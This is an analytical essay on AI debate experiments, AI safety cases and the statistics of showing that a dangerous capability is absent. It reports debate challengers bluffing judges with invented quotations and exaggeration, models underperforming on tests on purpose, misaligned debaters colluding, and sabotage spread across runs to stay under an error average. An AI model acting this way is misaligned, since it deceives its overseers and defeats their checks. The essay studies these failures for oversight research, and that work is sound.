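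| What determined the proponent's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading a challenger's critique | 74.7% |
| The known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate made a small gain of 2.1 points out of a possible 4.7, or about 45 percent of the gap. Kenton and colleagues concede that they overstate the certainty of their results by treating repeated attempts at one problem as independent. The more useful result is that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. On a task without known answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

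A burden of production did not have the same effect by itself. In one variant without a challenger, the proponent had to set out its solution in short numbered steps. Its accuracy peaked lower than with the judge alone and then fell quickly.

### The challenger learns to fool the judge

In preliminary runs, the challenger's critiques had no length limit. They grew much longer, and the challenger won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long texts. The proponent's accuracy then collapsed, as Kenton and colleagues explain in a commentary on the experiment. They responded by penalising critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. All three limits kept the proponent's accuracy stable, though at 150 words the challenger became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

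A word limit can prevent a challenger from fully explaining a sound objection. A challenger can point out an arithmetic mistake in 150 words, but that may be too few to explain a subtle error to a judge who knows less. The limit applies only to the text shown to the judge, so the challenger can reason privately at any length.

Even with a limit, the challenger quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, and announced catastrophic flaws in bold capitals. It also found real gaps in solutions. Under one version of its instructions, it was supposed to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later, because it earned reward only from votes against the proponent.

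In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to reward the challenger. The challenger learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the right verdict. A challenger can therefore identify a wrong solution and still fail to meet a burden of persuasion.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of a concurrent experiment on Qwen models, in which the judge's decisions got worse during training. In that experiment's "propose-critique-decide" protocol, the proponent offers a solution to a mathematics problem, the challenger criticises it, and a much smaller Llama model decides. In a longer version, the proponent replies and the challenger has a final turn.

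This challenger learned to condemn every solution as incomplete or inadequate, in harsh and emotional language. In the longer version, it also learned to say in its first critique that the solution appeared correct, then declare it incorrect in its last turn, which the proponent could not answer. The judge rejected a growing number of correct solutions. The same happened with a stronger judge, but more slowly.

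Even so, the proponent's solutions kept getting more accurate. With the weaker judge, they ended up more accurate than after training without a challenger, though less accurate than after training on the correct answers. These results come from runs with only one random seed, so repeating the experiment could change the ranking.

### Who gets the last word?

A debater who speaks second can adapt to what the first has said. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) compared turn-based and simultaneous debates on subjective questions and found that taking turns favours the second debater. In a short debate about a solution, the challenger has both this advantage and the last word. The proponent's solution has to survive any critique, while the challenger needs only one critique that works against that solution.

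The simplest fix is to let the proponent reply. In the Google DeepMind experiment, a reply made no difference with the standard judge. The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than fifty words. The challenger bluffed against this judge by inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted the bluff. Letting the proponent reply raised accuracy almost to the level debate had reached with the standard judge. But the proponent, now speaking last, argued much as the challenger had, with capital letters and accusations.

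Another proposal is for both sides to write their final statements at the same time. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used simultaneous turns throughout, partly to avoid favouring the second speaker. Simultaneous statements stop either side from tailoring its last turn to the other's, but each can still make a false claim that the other can't answer. Banning new objections in the final turn would more directly stop the challenger from raising one that can't be answered, but it would also exclude a real flaw that the challenger noticed late.

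The researchers who ran the Qwen experiment also suggest heavily penalizing a challenger when the proponent shows that its critique is baseless. But if the judge who fell for baseless critiques also decides which critiques deserve the penalty, a persuasive proponent could use it to punish honest criticism.

### Is the judge strict or broken?

Kenton and colleagues compare their challenger to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the truth. They plan to keep only the proponent's first answer once the model is in use and to discard the challenger's arguments. On this view, the challenger may lie as long as its attacks improve the proponent's answers, and a challenger that often wins is just setting a high standard of proof.

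The argument is sound up to a point. Training commonly compares several attempts at the same problem, so a proponent can learn from a harsh judge if that judge accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Consider three imaginary judges, each of whom sees equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions:

| Judge | Accepts correct solutions | Accepts wrong solutions | Challenger wins |
|---|---|---|---|
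| Lenient | 90% | 60% | 25% |
| Strict | 40% | 10% | 75% |
| Broken | 25% | 25% | 75% |

The lenient and strict judges both give a correct solution a 30-point advantage, so a proponent can learn from either of them, but not from the broken judge. The challenger wins equally often before the strict and broken judges, so its success rate can't be used to tell them apart.

With word limits, the Google DeepMind judge stayed about as good at separating correct solutions from wrong ones for much of the training, which is consistent with a judge that had become stricter. Without limits, its accuracy collapsed, which is consistent with a broken judge. In the Qwen experiment, the judge was probably still favouring better solutions while rejecting many correct ones. Such a judge can be good enough for training but would be poor at deciding whether to accept a particular claim. The strict judge in the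 table rejects 60 percent of correct solutions, and its usefulness in training doesn't help a developer whose sound claim it rejects.

### Do more rounds help?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate without training any of the models. A strong model, the proposer, solved a problem, and a second copy of it could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged the solution. In three of five model pairings, debate lowered judges' rate of accepting wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, compared with hearing only the proposer. Their rate of rejecting correct solutions hardly changed.

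Elasky and colleagues later added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* The scores below combine the judge's performance on correct and on wrong solutions, and a perfect judge would score 1:

| Task and models (debaters / judge) | Solution only | Solution and proponent's defence | Solution and one critique | Full debate with rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
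| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

A single critique produced nearly all the benefit, and rebuttals added little or nothing. The mathematics judge did worse when the proponent defended the solution unopposed than when the judge saw only the solution. In the last row, where the challenger was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, no format helped.

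The judges also tended to follow the challenger when it was wrong. For the larger Qwen pair on code, the judge's recall, a measure of how often it reached the right verdict, was 0.875 when the challenger was right and 0.466 when the challenger was wrong. The figures were 0.903 and 0.564 for gpt-oss, and 0.775 and 0.522 for a smaller Qwen pair. Challengers probably make more mistakes on hard problems, which would explain part of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect the judges were mostly "rubber stamping" the critiques.

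In the earlier paper by Elasky and colleagues, the larger Qwen pair's judge did its own checking in 98 percent of the full debates reviewed, which is hard to reconcile with that suspicion. But the percentage covers only debates in which the judge reached the correct verdict, so it doesn't show how often the judge did its own checking when a mistaken challenger misled it.

Julian Michael, a debate researcher, objected that a challenger who is allowed to agree is not an adversary, and that the method is closer to an assisted grader. The option to agree probably explains why rebuttals mattered so little, because a challenger with no reason to bluff leaves the proponent less to correct. The weakened Google DeepMind judge, by contrast, needed the rebuttal because its challenger bluffed constantly.

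An earlier study suggested that debaters were not really answering each other. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters by having copies of a model argue against each other, and reported that judges became 4 percentage points more accurate. But the judges did about as well when neither side had seen the other's arguments, so either the debaters' refutations were poor or the judges could not use them.

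Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found more benefit from extra rounds by using a method called *best-of-N* to imitate the pressure of training. The method generates many answers and selects those the judge rates highest. For each of 28 questions, the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals to every critique, at about $500 per question.

On programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge preferred lowered accuracy when there was no challenger. With a critique, selection raised accuracy, and adding a rebuttal raised it further. A rebuttal also helped on visual logic puzzles. On formal proofs in the language Lean, a critique helped but a rebuttal made results worse. The proponent also gained more there from extra time to think than from debate.

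Choosing the most damaging of several critiques instead of an ordinary one made no clear difference to accuracy. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped much more than picking the harshest one. Kenton and colleagues reached a different conclusion in preliminary runs, where challengers that did not train alongside the proponent did no better than having no challenger. The results may differ because best-of-N only chooses among answers the model already gives, while a model in training can learn a trick that works on many problems and use it against a challenger that never adapts.

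The judge can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. One of Arcadia's programming problems asks how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The proponent's formula was wrong, and gives 6 for a centre with two neighbours. One critique tried this case, miscalculated the true answer as 6 and found no error. The judge then put the chance that the solution was correct at 59 percent. Another critique said that the true answer was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. Arcadia presents the second critique as a successful counterexample, but it also contained a miscalculation. The true answer is 5, because the first step reaches one neighbour and getting from there to the other takes four more on average.

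### An attempt at prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou tried to train models for the protocol in which the challenger assigns probabilities. They used small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and questions about passages several thousand words long. Two stronger commercial models stood in for the human who decides the last sub-claim.

The challenger's accuracy stayed around 0.6 in the main run, and in a sample debate the challenger gave almost every sub-claim a probability near 0.5. The proponent's behaviour barely changed during training. It often split a claim into sub-claims that had little to do with it, so a correct decision about a sub-claim gave the models little information about the original claim.

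Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models can learn through training, and say that it does not refute the theory. Their evidence for a structural cause is weak, because models this small may have been unable to do the task. The debates were also shallow, and none tested an obfuscated argument. The experiment does show that the protocol's rewards can work as intended only if the proponent can already divide a claim sensibly.

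### What mathematics and code leave out

A wrong program fails on some input, and a wrong answer to a mathematics problem differs from the right one. But whether a model is safe enough to release depends partly on how people will use it, and there is no answer key when the decision is made. Wording also matters more in disputes about safety. The challenger's quibbles about definitions in mathematics rarely won a majority of the judge's votes, but the main disagreement over whether a risk is "acceptable" may be about what the word means, and a judge would find it harder to tell a quibble from a serious objection.

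Experiments with people give some idea of how debate works on less clear-cut questions. Carro and colleagues asked people about little-known scientific developments before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while a conversation with a single adviser did not help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85 to 79 percent, though the fall could be due to chance.

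Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. They rewrote one side's speeches to include devices such as jargon, padding or logical fallacies. This shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. They kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary bad rhetoric may have less effect, although training selects for persuasive rhetoric in a similar way.

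Safety disputes may also involve a model that is trying to deceive. Kenton and colleagues instructed some proponents to give wrong answers. The rewards soon overrode the instruction, but the researchers regard this as a mild test and warn that two models that are already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge instead of competing.

None of these experiments measured stalling. Every debate ended in a verdict after a fixed number of turns, so a challenger could win by bluster but not by postponing the decision.

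## What must a safety case show, and when may reviewers stop objecting?

The debates in those experiments ended after a fixed number of turns, but a safety review can go on as long as anyone has doubts. Dangerous industries have faced this problem for decades. In Britain, the operator of a nuclear plant or an oil platform has to argue in writing that the facility is safe, and a regulator decides whether the argument is good enough.

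This arrangement grew out of accidents. After a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, Parliament made commercial nuclear sites obtain licences. In 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended safety cases for the whole offshore industry, and regulations made in 1992 required every installation to have one accepted by the Health and Safety Executive. New platforms could not start work until their case was accepted. Existing platforms could keep operating during the review, but only until November 1995, which limited what an operator could gain by delaying the review.

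British law generally requires an operator to make the risk of an accident "as low as reasonably practicable", not to show that an accident is impossible. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which concerned a miner killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed, the Court of Appeal explained that an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose a precaution costs £2 million and would prevent £1 million of expected harm. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but an inspector could still insist on it, because the law fixes no ratio and twice the benefit may not be grossly disproportionate. In a prosecution under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, the employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

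This test lets the operator end an argument. When an inspector asks for another safety valve, the operator can fit it or show that its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Both sides can estimate how often valves fail, but it is much harder to estimate how much risk another month of testing would remove from an AI model.

### The parts of a case

A safety case needs an argument as well as test reports. Bloomfield and Rushby recount in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) that engineers began in the 1970s to require an argument explaining how the design, checks and tests together make a system safe. In the 1990s they started to organise that argument as a tree, with a general claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom.

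The template by Goemans and colleagues applies this structure to cyberattacks. Its top claim is that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, because the model could not do serious damage even without safeguards. Someone else has to decide beforehand what counts as unacceptable. The case divides attacks into conventional ones, which the developer can test for, and novel ones, which the developer can only watch for after release.

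For conventional attacks, the developer describes who might attack, what they might target and how. One example is a person with no security training who uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text.

| What the developer claims | Evidence | Where a reviewer can attack |
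|---|---|---|
| The list of possible attacks includes the easiest dangerous ones. | Research on threats, expert opinion | Governments may keep some methods of attack secret. |
| A model that fails the exercises could not help with a real attack. | Trials with people of known skill | Commercial pressure may lead evaluators to pick tasks the model does badly. |
| The model scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice. | Test results, independent review | Somebody may have run or read the tests wrongly. |
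| The testers drew out the model's best performance. | Records of their methods, extra training on the task | Attackers may have better data, or the model may have underperformed on purpose. |
| The developer would notice a novel attack and withdraw the model in time. | Monitoring, an emergency plan | Harm may come too fast, and withdrawing a model costs money. |

When the developer divides a claim into parts, it must also claim that no part is missing. The division into conventional and novel attacks is complete by definition. But Goemans and colleagues also assume that tests can underestimate a model for only two main reasons: the testers made too little effort, or the model deliberately underperformed. They give no evidence for this assumption, so a reviewer can fairly ask why there is no third reason.

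Another weak point is the focus on the easiest attacks. Goemans and colleagues reason that a model that can't help with these is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere, but AI models' abilities are uneven, so a model might fail an exercise that people find easy and still be useful for something harder.

### Should the developer have to prove safety?

In a safety case, the developer must argue first. In some AI evaluations, an outside team looks for danger instead, and the model is presumed safe if the team finds none. Critics of that practice want developers to give evidence of safety to a government-approved reviewer, much as drug companies do with the US Food and Drug Administration. The access-to-evidence principle supports their position, because the developer has the model, the training records and most of the people who understand them.

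Their opponents reply that such a rule amounts to a ban, because nobody knows what a proof of safety for a powerful model would look like, and a regulator who required literal proof could never approve such a model. They add that if the regulator interpreted "proof" loosely, it might accept six thousand pages of paperwork that only a large company could afford to produce, or proof of something narrow, such as that the model never produces a racial slur.

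This reply confuses the burden of persuasion with the standard of proof. British operators carry the burden without having to prove that nothing can go wrong. But a lower standard helps only if some argument can meet it. A developer can argue that a weak model lacks dangerous abilities, but if a model clearly has them, the developer must argue that safeguards will contain it or that it will not misuse them. In *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate*, Buhl and colleagues outline an argument that a model will not misuse its abilities, but they concede that current techniques cannot make it strong. Under a demanding standard, the rule could therefore effectively ban the most capable models until safety research improves. Its supporters have to accept that or say how much doubt they would tolerate.

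Opponents also worry that careful developers would fall behind careless ones. That is a good objection to a voluntary rule, since a company that waits for proof may just let a rival release first. A law that binds every developer in a country avoids this problem among domestic companies, but they could still fall behind foreign rivals.

If regulators accept only tests of a model's behaviour, passing the tests could become a substitute for safety, even though training an honest model may be easier than catching a deceptive one. Regulators can reduce this danger by also accepting arguments about how the developer trained the model.

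### "Safe anyway"

A developer that has to write its own safety case wants the case to succeed. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The fleet had a safety case. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) quotes Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of the disaster, which found that everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Writing the case had become "essentially a paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise". The review also found that the contractor had left many hazards open when it handed over its work and had not told its customer how many.

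The people responsible for the Nimrod were formally required to show that it was safe, but in practice they presumed that it was, much as Whately presumed in favor of existing institutions.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, expect the same bias in AI companies. A developer might test a model on tasks harder than a real attack, see it fail, and conclude that it is harmless. They recommend three rounds of criticism, first by the team that wrote the case, then by colleagues who did not, and finally by outsiders. They report that an outside review of one missile defence system found a risk of accidental launch.

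They compare the developer and its critics to opposing lawyers, whose biases largely cancel out. This is optimistic, because opposite biases cancel only if they are about equally strong and the judge can see through both. A critic employed by the developer may be too gentle, and the debate experiments produced challengers that condemned nearly everything because they were rewarded for it.

### What happens when somebody has a doubt?

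One way to counter bias in a safety case is to build it by addressing doubts. In 1620 Francis Bacon proposed supporting a scientific theory by refuting the reasons it might be false, a method now called eliminative induction. In eliminative argumentation, which applies this method to safety, engineers list specific reasons for doubt, called defeaters, and try to resolve each one.

Suppose a developer claims that it would take a dangerous model offline within a day, and offers a successful drill as evidence. A reviewer could deny the claim, perhaps because copies of the model are already public. She could challenge the evidence because the drill used an older system. Or she could accept the evidence but deny that the claim follows, because a drill shows that executives can shut the model down, but they might still refuse when doing so would cost them revenue.

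Diemert and colleagues admit that listing doubts only moves the problem, because reviewers then have to ask whether the list is complete. Making the list does at least prompt people to look for what might be wrong.

In Assurance 2.0, the method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, a reviewer can attach a note as vague as "I think there is something wrong here" to any part of the argument (*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, 2024). The claim it affects then counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim. This is very close to the shifting burden theory of critical questions, in which asking a question is enough to defeat an argument until somebody answers it.

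Somebody then has to investigate. There are several ways to deal with the doubt about the executives:

- **Refute it.** The developer shows that the doubt is mistaken, for example with evidence that the same executives withdrew an earlier model at great cost.
- **Fix the problem.** The developer gives an outside body the power to shut the model down, so the doubt no longer applies.
- **Accept it.** The developer shows that the doubt matters too little to affect the decision, and records it as a residual doubt.

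The developer bears the burden of persuasion throughout, because the claim stays unsupported if the investigation is inconclusive. Developers are also supposed to raise doubts about their own work, and reviewers may raise doubts without evidence.

A reviewer can easily stall a safety case by objecting without giving reasons. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) warns against one kind of endless exchange, in which a reviewer denies a claim and the developer simply denies the denial. A reply should usually attack something specific in the argument behind the objection. But this helps only when there is such an argument. A reviewer who never explains her doubt leaves the developer to guess the reason for it, and she can raise another doubt the next day.

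**Counting doubts.** *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that gives the number of resolved defeaters, or doubts, out of the total, such as 18 out of 20. A reviewer can lower this score with trivial objections, and a developer can bring it to 98 out of 100 by adding 80 easy doubts and resolving them all. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about defeaters that inflate confidence. It recommends recording how serious each doubt is and the reasons for including or dismissing it, so that other reviewers can check the reasoning.

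**Calculating confidence.** Assigning probabilities has not worked much better. Barrett and colleagues calculated that a fragment of the cyber case with only seven components would need 99.3 percent confidence in each component to reach 95 percent overall. They used two formulas from Assurance 2.0 that Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending in August 2025 because the formulas ignore how the parts of an argument support one another. Oddly, deleting a branch of evidence raised the calculated confidence.

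Barrett and colleagues also had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini play different experts and estimate how likely each defeater in the cyber template was to hold. For seven of the eight, the average was between 62 and 73 percent. The eighth, that a model might scheme to defeat attempts to draw out its abilities, averaged 19 percent. The estimates varied little between runs, but copies of one small model can easily make the same mistake. A more useful suggestion is that developers first address the doubts that are likely to be right, would do the most damage to the case and take little effort to resolve.

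### Which doubts may remain?

Bloomfield and Rushby's stopping condition is that the case should be *indefeasible*, which means that people have looked thoroughly for doubts and are confident that none remains that would change the decision. Doubts that would not change it may remain.

For each remaining doubt, the developer must show that the risk of having misjudged it is small, given the worst harm that could result. Small risks can also add up. If each doubt has a 0.1 percent chance of hiding a serious flaw, ten doubts carry a combined risk of at most 1 percent, but a hundred could carry as much as 10 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise say that ten minor doubts might be acceptable where a hundred would not. They don't accept any doubt whose own risk is above the threshold for concern.

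Some doubts about AI can't pass this test because nobody can estimate the risk. The cyber template relies on monitoring to catch novel attacks. If a reviewer doubts that monitoring would catch them in time, the developer has to estimate how likely and how harmful an undetected attack would be. But the developer chose monitoring because it could not foresee such attacks. Barrett and colleagues suggest arguing that society could withstand and recover from the harm, but that argument would need its own safety case.

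The more recent *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked example about AI agents at a company called RobotCorp, with a table of defeaters. One defeater is that an agent might act faster than its overseers can respond. It is rated "High" and marked "Acknowledged, unresolved", though according to the accompanying text, an open defeater is not evidence that the case will fail. Leaving it open is reasonable in a draft, since a known gap is better than a hidden one. At final review, however, a serious unresolved doubt would leave the top claim unsupported under the rules of Assurance 2.0.

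A developer can sometimes settle for a weaker claim instead. Diemert and colleagues give the example of a sorting program that has passed inspection and testing but has no mathematical proof of correctness. Its engineers can claim moderate confidence now and high confidence once they have the proof. For an AI model, moderate confidence might justify a limited release but not a general one.

The stopping condition makes sense for a reviewer who wants the truth, because a doubt that can't change the decision isn't worth more work. But a reviewer who wants delay can always claim that her doubt might change the decision, and a developer in a hurry can always deny it, so someone else has to rule on the disagreement. In the offshore industry the regulator does this, whereas an AI company that reviews its own safety case can accept its own residual doubts.

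### A safety case built on debate

Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for a model that may be slightly better than people at AI research and might try to sabotage it. The developer trains the model through debate and then runs it in an offline data centre, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, before resetting everything. People use the resulting research paper only if it survives every one of a series of debates. The developer must defend four claims:

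| Claim | Main difficulty | Where failure leaves the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to their best play. | The model may avoid trying strategies that training would reinforce. | Theorems about best play do not apply to this model. |
| Debaters at their best play give few wrong answers. | Human judges may share a bias, and some true arguments are unstable. | If judges are biased, training rewards falsehoods. If only stability fails, the model gives no answer, which is safe but less useful. |
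| The error rate stays low once the model is in use. | Training has to continue throughout, and often enough. | Good results in training no longer show that the model is honest. |
| A few errors cannot cause a disaster. | Subtle errors could accumulate, or separate runs could coordinate. | The developer must restrict the model further or not use it. |

The last claim depends on simple arithmetic. If the model takes 1,000 actions in a run and 0.5 percent of them are bad, the developer should expect about five bad actions. If sabotage takes 50, the margin is wide. But 0.5 percent is an average. Over 100 runs it allows 500 bad actions, so a model could save 50 of them for one run and carry out the sabotage without exceeding the average. The sketch relies on continual retraining and on isolating the runs from each other to prevent this.

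Buhl and colleagues say they don't know how to show that a model has tried every rewarding strategy, and they leave the space for evidence of stability blank. Reviewers can therefore see what is missing without having to search for it. The safety case is also restricted to settings where a few mistakes do little harm. If one mistake could be catastrophic, the fourth claim is false, and the third also fails because retraining would come too late.

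### Evidence before arguments

Reviewers can only test a claim that is specific enough to be wrong. The cyber template makes such a claim by comparing a model's score with an apprentice's. Cotra (2026), who works at the evaluator METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to verify or disprove. She adds that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made a model safer or only better at the tests.

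Cotra concludes that outside investigators should spend less effort checking safety cases and more producing evidence. They would form hypotheses about the risk, look for ways to test them and publish as many of their findings as they can. Other companies could then copy methods that work, and outside scientists could judge the evaluators as well as the developers. For example, METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face described the investigators' methods, though it left out their prompts and code.

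This amounts to putting a burden of production before any burden of persuasion, much as American courts do with employers accused of discrimination. But an employer that gives no reason can lose its case, whereas an AI company that publishes only vague claims loses nothing unless a law or contract penalizes it. If the additional evidence were inconclusive, it would also remain unclear who wins. Cotra expects the industry to need shared, enforced standards eventually, and those standards would have to include a default outcome.

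## What does it prove when a test finds no dangerous capability?

Failed attempts are often a developer's main evidence that a model is harmless. The cyber safety case template, for example, relies on a model doing badly in hacking exercises. But a failure is much weaker evidence than a success. Breaking into a practice network once proves that a model can do it, but a model that has failed a hundred times may still succeed on the next attempt. The failures only show that it probably doesn't succeed often.

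Successes also need some checking, because a model may have seen the answers during training. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI then built a new version from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, and in the process it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

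### How many failures are enough?

Let p be the probability that a model succeeds on one attempt, and suppose that attempts are independent. The probability that it fails all n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support the claim that p is below 1 percent, a tester asks how often a model with p = 0.01 would produce a clean result, meaning no successes at all. At 95 percent confidence, the answer must be at most 5 percent:

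0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

The tester therefore needs 299 attempts. To claim that p is below 0.1 percent, the tester needs 2,995, by the same calculation with 0.999. When p is small, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

"95 percent confidence" means that a model with a rate of 1 percent or more would produce a clean result at most 5 percent of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95 percent chance of being below 1 percent. As with any argument from ignorance, someone who had good reason to expect danger before the test should still be worried afterwards.

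A low success rate may also offer little reassurance if attackers can keep trying. At 0.1 percent per attempt, a thousand independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one success. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for attacks with several steps, the value of a clean result depends on how much progress a failed attempt erases. Suppose an attack has two steps and the model has a 1 percent chance at each. If every failure sends it back to the start, it has about a 1 percent chance of finishing within 100 attempts. If it can resume from the step it reached, the chance is about 27 percent.

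### Stopping early, testing again and testing many things

A tester who fixes the number of attempts in advance may waste many of them. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose a sequential test, which lets the tester check the results after every attempt and stop once they are clear enough. They report that when the capability is absent, this test gives the same guarantees as a fixed-length test with up to 40 percent fewer attempts on average.

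The tester keeps a running score. Suppose a success rate of 1 percent is unacceptable and a rate of 0.1 percent is acceptable. At these rates, the standard formula, given in *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026), adds ln(0.999/0.99), or about 0.009, for each failure and subtracts ln(0.01/0.001), or about 2.3, for each success. The tester clears the model if the score reaches 3.0 and stops without clearing it if the score falls to −3.0. A model that never succeeds passes after 332 attempts, and each success adds about 254 to the number of failures needed to pass.

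That is slightly more than 299. But the 299-attempt test allows no successes, so it would hold back a model with the acceptable rate about a quarter of the time. A fixed test that makes each kind of mistake at most 5 percent of the time needs 628 attempts. For a model with the acceptable rate, the sequential test needs about 425 attempts on average.

A sequential test can run for a long time if the score stays between the two limits. The version in *agent-risk* (2026) therefore also stops when a preset supply of test cases runs out, without certifying the system. The default outcome thus goes against the side that wants the certificate.

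Without a rule on retesting, a developer could repeat a test until it found no dangerous capability. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of failing all 299 attempts in a test, so a developer who can run the test 14 times has about an even chance of getting at least one run with no successes. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024), which applies an engineering method to software, notes the need for a well-defined process for what happens after a system fails to pass.

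Testing many capabilities also makes a false clean result more likely. Suppose a developer runs 299 attempts for each of ten capabilities, and the model's true success rate is 1 percent for all of them. The chance that at least one test will record no successes, and so wrongly suggest a rate below 1 percent, is about 40 percent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5 percent error rate by ten, which raises the requirement to 528 attempts per capability. The Simes correction ranks the ten results and applies a strict limit to the strongest and looser limits to the rest, but in its basic form it shows only that at least one capability is below the threshold.

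Whether a developer needs to correct for running several tests depends on how it uses the results. If each of ten tests has at most a 5 percent chance of missing a capability above the threshold, and the developer will release a model only when all ten find nothing, no correction is needed. A model with even one such capability has to pass the test for it, so it is released at most 5 percent of the time. The correction matters when the developer acts on each result separately, for example by removing the safeguards against cyberattacks while keeping those against biological weapons.

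Bukkapatnam and Karuturi conclude that several widely cited evaluations that reported no dangerous capability were too small for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, finds a similar problem in eight public sets of test questions. Seven had at least 299 questions, but even the largest, with 2,100, was too small to support a claim of "below 0.1 percent".

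### What a clean result adds

Kaur also calculates how far a result should change somebody's mind. Take a set of 520 harmful requests, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, and suppose that a model's rate of harmful answers is either some high value or half of it, with each equally likely at the start. Kaur's formulas give these probabilities that the model has the higher rate:

| Possible rates | After no harmful answers | After one harmful answer |
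|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 49% | 66% |

A clean result is strong evidence of safety if a dangerous model would give harmful answers fairly often, but very weak evidence if it would give them rarely. Kaur finds that, in a test of 520 requests, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer if the higher of the two harmful-answer rates being compared is above about 0.13 percent. This compares only how strong the evidence is, not which rate it favours. A single harmful answer counts against the model only if the higher rate is below about 0.27 percent. At a rate of 1 percent, for example, a model would typically give about five harmful answers, so seeing only one points towards the safer rate.

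A single dangerous answer can never be strong evidence that a model gives such answers at twice a given rate rather than at that rate, because doubling the rate at most doubles the chance of seeing one. But if the question is whether the model can give such an answer at all, a single answer that testers can reproduce is nearly decisive. If their method raises a false alarm one time in 100, the answer multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by 100. A test that finds no dangerous answer hardly changes those odds.

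As with any standard of proof, how much evidence is enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two rates are considered equally likely before testing. Kaur calculates that a clean result is then enough only if it covers 915 requests when the higher rate is 1 percent, or 92,097 when it is 0.01 percent. For the rarest harms, Kaur thinks developers should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

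### Why real tests prove less

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and resemble what an attacker would do. Benchmarks often include many versions of one request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If each group of versions contains 25 requests and the answers within it are only slightly correlated (0.1), the usual correction reduces 520 requests to the equivalent of about 150 independent ones.

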